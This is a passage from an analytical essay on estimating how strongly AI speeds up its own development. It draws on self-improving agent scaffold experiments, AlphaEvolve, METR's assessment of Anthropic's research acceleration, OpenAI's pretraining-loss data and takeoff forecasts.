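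r ≈ 0.55 / 1.74 ≈ 0.32

This happens to equal the figure for the US economy, but other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| Input | Output | r |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, equal cost per iteration | Odds | 0.32 |
| Spending, iterations after agent 24 cost 50% more | Odds | 0.26 |
| Spending, equal cost per iteration | Share of tasks solved | 0.18 |
| Spending, equal cost per iteration | Tasks solved per dollar, if the final agent costs 25% more to run than agent 24 | about 0 |
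| Spending plus $100,000 for earlier human work (invented) | Odds | 2.9 |

The largest problem, shown in the last row, is that nobody knows what share of the earlier work to count. r compares doublings of output with doublings of all the research so far, and people had already built the base model, the first scaffold and the search procedure before the run began. Adding $100,000 for that work changes r ninefold.

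The output has no natural unit either. If doubling the odds takes as much skill as making the agent eight times as efficient, r triples, because an eightfold gain is three doublings. Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score would help, because dollars and tokens have a clear meaning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines research capability this way, as the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. But the published runs don't report what each agent would spend to reach a given score.

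### Separating feedback from difficulty

The product f × r is easier to interpret than r alone. It measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rise in difficulty, and it stays the same if we measure ability by the square or cube of the odds. Burtsev calls a similar ratio the recursive reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. In his model too, small improvements amplify themselves when this number exceeds 1.

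A single curve is not enough to estimate this product. If R rises by f percent for each 1 percent rise in A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(fλ−β), so we can estimate only the difference between β and fλ from the curve. A fixed improver whose task gets moderately harder can produce the same curve as a rapidly improving one whose task gets much harder. As Burtsev notes, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

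The version with a frozen modifier can in principle separate the two, because its f is zero. The growth equation has the solution

(odds / starting odds)^n = 1 + n × g × t

where g is the initial growth rate per iteration, t is the number of iterations, and n = β − fλ. The full run's scores fit n ≈ 3.0 and g ≈ 0.27. If the frozen version started with the same g, its final score of 39.0% requires n ≈ 5.0, which is β itself. The feedback fλ is then 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0, and

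f × r = fλ / β ≈ 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.4

On this reading, agents got better at modifying themselves, but the gains offset only 40% of the rising difficulty. This estimate is very uncertain because each version was run only once, and small differences in the final score change it a lot. If the frozen version had finished at 45%, f × r would be about 0.2, and if it had finished at 35%, about 0.5. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Matching the two versions by dollars spent instead of iterations also lowers the result to about 0.2. The calculation could not have given a value above 1, because the full run's growth slowed on this scale, so the frozen version only helps estimate how far below 1 the value is.

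If we extend the full run's curve backward, the formula also implies that the first agent represents only 1.2 iterations of earlier research, or about $330. This is absurd, because the agent relied on a base model for most of its reasoning and on decades of software engineering.

The frozen base model also limits what f can be. When an AI company improves its software, the next model may be better at every part of research. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only the tools and workflow around the model improve, and o1 doesn't get better at diagnosing problems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case, in which AI improves only one part of a two-part process. If both parts use equal resources at first, reducing one part's use to zero at most doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress can then come in a "growth spurt" that ends when the other part uses most of the resources.

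Other features of the run also distort the estimate of β. The early edits added missing tools, which made growth very fast at first and the later slowdown steeper. With n = 3.0, each doubling of the odds takes eight times as many iterations as the last, while the published estimates for AI research imply a β of about 1. If flawed tasks cap the score below 100%, the odds also level off, which makes β look even larger. Comparisons between systems are distorted too, because researchers designed the Mendel Gödel Machine's better kinds of edit. A forecaster who plotted successive systems as one curve would mistake the gains from that human research for feedback.

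### An experiment with improvers of different quality

A better experiment would independently vary the improver and the agent it works on. Researchers would save the meta agents and task agents from several stages of a run, then let each meta agent work on each task agent with the same budget and measure imp@k, the gain a frozen meta agent achieves. The numbers in the table are invented and show the percentage by which each improver raises the odds of success.

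| Improver | Early task agent | Middle task agent | Late task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Late | 19.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Every improver in a column starts from the same agent, so the gains down a column show how much improving skill grows. Here each improver achieves 1.4 times the gain of the one before. The gains across a row show how much harder improvement becomes, since the same improver achieves half as much at each stage as at the previous one. On these numbers, f × r is ln(1.4) / ln(2) ≈ 0.49. Growth would accelerate only if each new improver achieved more than twice its predecessor's gain from the same starting agent.

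An ordinary run measures only the diagonal, where the gains fall from 10% to 7% to 4.9%. The gains would be the same if improvers never got better and each stage of difficulty reduced the gain by only 30%.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar criterion. A system shows recursive gain when it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a sequence of systems, so two stages aren't enough. The MetaRSI-v1 experiment compared only two improvers from a common start, which is one step down a column. The revised improver gained about 1.5 times as much as the original.

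The "ignition test" in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. In eight days, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749.

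However, that human-built agent also wrote every rewrite in the main run, so the rising score contains no feedback from better improvers. In the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether an evolved agent could do that job better. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had either that agent itself or the human-built one improve it, with three runs of 50 steps for each improver. The average final scores were 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-built one.

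The evolved improver reached its final level after about 20 steps, versus about 40 in the comparison runs, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to establish a difference. They write that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive because it would require more runs and an evaluation of each final agent on other benchmarks. The final averages are all close to the main run's 0.778, so the benchmark or the base model may have left little room for a better improver to score higher.

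Mathematics grading would be a cheaper setting. Detecting a change in the growth of improving skill would take about 40 runs at each of three stages, according to the earlier calculation. Each measurement uses 22 million tokens, and the run that produces each meta agent uses 84 million, so the total is at most about 12.7 billion tokens. That is about $64,000 at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, plus the cost of the robot simulations. This budget covers one column of the table, and the other columns would require more measurements but few new source runs. As in the earlier design, the task agent should already answer in the right format.

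The experiment should also record the time per generation. Liu and colleagues note that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and they ask researchers to measure gains, time, resources and transfer together. An iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours, while training a leading model can take three months or more. In Burtsev's model, adding research capacity eventually stops speeding up the amplification, because the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can feed back into research. Even if f × r were the same in both settings, the speed of AI development couldn't be inferred from the speed of a scaffold run.

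### Using small experiments in takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI would advance once it does most AI research. Ho and Whitfill argue that theory and historical statistics have yielded most of what they can, and that experiments are now the best way to improve such forecasts. They suggest, for example, giving researchers random computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI agents could replace the human researchers in such a test, making it much cheaper. Agents that modify scaffolds would be cheaper still, and researchers can restart them from identical copies, which is impossible with a team of people.

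Ho and Whitfill also caution that an experiment may rest on the same flawed model as the historical estimates, and that only a company with enough computing power for a leading model can check whether small-scale results hold at full scale. The growth equation comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year, but forecasters apply it to research workforces that might grow a thousandfold.

Some readers doubt the whole approach. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's Effective Altruism Forum post asks why researchers don't study the real tasks that AI would have to automate, and obstacles such as learning from little data or learning continually. This is a fair objection to scaffold experiments in particular, because a frozen model can't overcome such obstacles by rewriting its tools. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worries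 that formal presentation makes crude estimates look like real evidence. The value of 0.4 calculated above could easily mislead in that way if someone quoted it without its assumptions.

Other forecasts would hardly change with a better estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden write that the scenario *AI 2027* relied more on how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance than on r. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it an 8% chance.

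A scaffold experiment would change a forecast most if it reliably found f × r above 1, because the feedback would have outpaced the difficulty even without better models. A value below 1 would change the forecast little, since we should expect one with the base model frozen whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reliable value above 1 has a 10% chance if an explosion is possible and a 1% chance if it isn't. Observing it would multiply the odds of an explosion by 10, while a value below 1 would lower them by only 9%. Even a value above 1 might reflect a short spurt on tasks that a computer can check easily, so the experiment would have to cover several generations and more than one field.

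Such an experiment still couldn't show how much a better model contributes to building the next one. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Estimating r for AI development requires these figures, and hardly anyone outside the companies has them.

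## Evidence from AI companies that use AI to develop AI

Agent experiments keep the base model frozen, but AI companies replace theirs every few months and use the current model to help build the next. Their records could therefore contain evidence of this feedback, which the agent experiments leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the speedup to AI. But nobody can observe the same company working without AI, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

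### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve connects archive-based search directly to the development of a base model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system maintains a population of programs. A language model modifies the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The database can use MAP-Elites to keep the programs varied, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than its own code.

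Some of those programs run Google's own infrastructure. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data center scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler output among the uses. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025, it reported these savings:

- A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- Faster code for one matrix multiplication sped up that operation by 23% and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.
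- FlashAttention, another operation in transformers, ran up to 32.5% faster.

Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so the model helped speed up the training of its own successors, but the effect was small. A 23% speedup shortens an operation by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the training time, the operation took about 5% of the total, and further work on it could save no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. Google DeepMind's researchers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

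Later work has mostly applied AlphaEvolve to new problems, such as open questions in mathematics and code for computing on encrypted data. People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The improvement curves of similar systems flatten too. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems, each with 100 iterations. The typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through on mathematical tasks and halfway through on programming contests. That program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, though changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its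 score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

### How much of its code Claude writes

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, while Anthropic uses its model Claude throughout its engineering. In May 2026, Anthropic said Claude had written 80% of its merged code, meaning code that has passed review and entered the company's software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This daily amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer.

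Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Research also involves work other than coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose coding and other work matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Then eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

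Employees' estimates of their own productivity are no more reliable. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold gain from an early version of Claude Mythos, the company's largest model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate that the model sped up their work by a factor of only about 1.55. In May, METR (2026) criticized a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk from automated research. The sample was small, the framing and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

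### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's later assessment relied less on opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

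The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column of the table applies METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase in pace is 0.9, and AI's estimated share is 80% of that, or 0.72.

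| Analysis | Pace (old pace = 1) | Pace with only AI's share of the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Main estimate, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR says it would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3. It suggests that the figure is lower when all developers are included either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

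The share credited to AI is the hardest number to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on this project or see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a sensible reason, but outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

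Anthropic's public statements can also differ from its internal views. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

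Not all of Anthropic's incentives favor caution. Salvaggio notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, and a report of rapid progress could help the sale.

### Other causes of the faster pace

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't explain the acceleration. More staff is also an unlikely cause if Cotra is right that the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate.

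New methods developed by people are harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same method later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it credits AI with most of the remaining acceleration.

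Epoch AI found it similarly hard to separate the possible causes of the 2024 acceleration, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of one another. One of its four measures, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training has not emphasized those conditions.

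A single large model could also distort the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump alone, but those scores are still consistent with a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If both contributed equally before, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes two to three times. Finding better algorithms requires both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, labor must grow by the square of the algorithmic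 speedup, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries get used up sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

This is far above Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 from the spring. Under the same square-root rule, that factor would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 25%. Either AI assistance became several times more valuable in about half a year, or labor matters more than Cotra assumes, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The public evidence isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

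### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety limits. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The test data come from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that produced major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% for the first of these models to 47% for the last.

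*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 in the previous three years.

The fit shows when progress changed but not why. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for an ordinary explanation by default. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it succeeded, the human research and unused computing power from those years took effect together. On this account, progress was unusually slow before the change and was catching up afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise points out that the loss hardly changed between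 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

The way the loss was measured could partly explain the shape of the graph. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the loss. But that change came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain a break in February. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

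Loss is also a poor measure of what a finished model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that gap. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

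The reverse mismatch appears in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers, as summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that capability rose seven times faster.

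OpenAI's post suggests that AI had not yet transformed this part of research. Pachocki writes that an "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Since those advances would come later, the fall in 2026 may be due much more to people and chips than to AI.

### Whether the faster pace feeds on itself

A company can double its pace once and then stay at that pace, without any compounding. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, whose takeoff forecast appeared earlier, separates the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort leads to better models.

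He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He argues that a doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest bottleneck theories about the second step, though a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. He thinks the third step is slightly stronger because some recent gains came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but remains uncertain.

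A simple model shows why doubling the pace isn't enough. Suppose people and chips alone would produce one unit of progress per month, and each unit lets AI add a further fraction x. The pace then settles at

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1 / (1 − x)

A pace of 2 requires x = 0.5, and the 1.7 that remains after removing other causes requires x ≈ 0.41. The pace keeps rising without limit only if x reaches 1. In the growth equation, x corresponds to f × r, the strength of the feedback relative to the rising difficulty. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation also gave about 0.4, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match means little. Anthropic's pace may also still be rising, in which case x could be higher. A single estimate of the average pace over a year isn't enough to tell.

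Forecasters have reacted differently to the same assessment. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson is less confident, and his caution seems better supported, because the public data show only one change of pace. He also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates after that.

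### How the company evidence compares with the experiments

The agent experiments can compare an evolving improver with a frozen one from the same starting point, but both use a base model that never improves. Companies also improve the base model, and experiments suggest this produces larger gains than improving the agent built on it. For example, switching to GPT-5 helped the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent more than 8,000 evaluations of self-improvement had. But a company changes its models, training methods, chips and staff at the same time, and it can't observe how much progress it would have made without AI.

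Scaffold runs slow down while Anthropic speeds up, as we would expect if a frozen model limits the runs and new models remove that limit. But we would expect the same contrast if people had found better training methods and AI had contributed little. The experiments therefore make METR's explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

Both kinds of evidence also come mostly from tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Salvaggio describes an experiment that suggests agents are much weaker on other tasks. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for experiments, but they failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. SICA showed a milder form of this weakness when its later ideas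 kept repeating its early ones. If choosing the right question is the bottleneck in AI research, benchmark progress could speed up well before research progress does.

Companies could make their evidence more convincing with a controlled trial. For a few months, a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept the previous one. Both groups would have the same budget for experiments, and the company would compare how much computing their discoveries saved in training. The trial would probably understate the benefit because teams share code and ideas, but it would still separate the effect of AI assistance from the effects of hiring, chips and methods that reach every team at once. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the benefit is growing, and how quickly.
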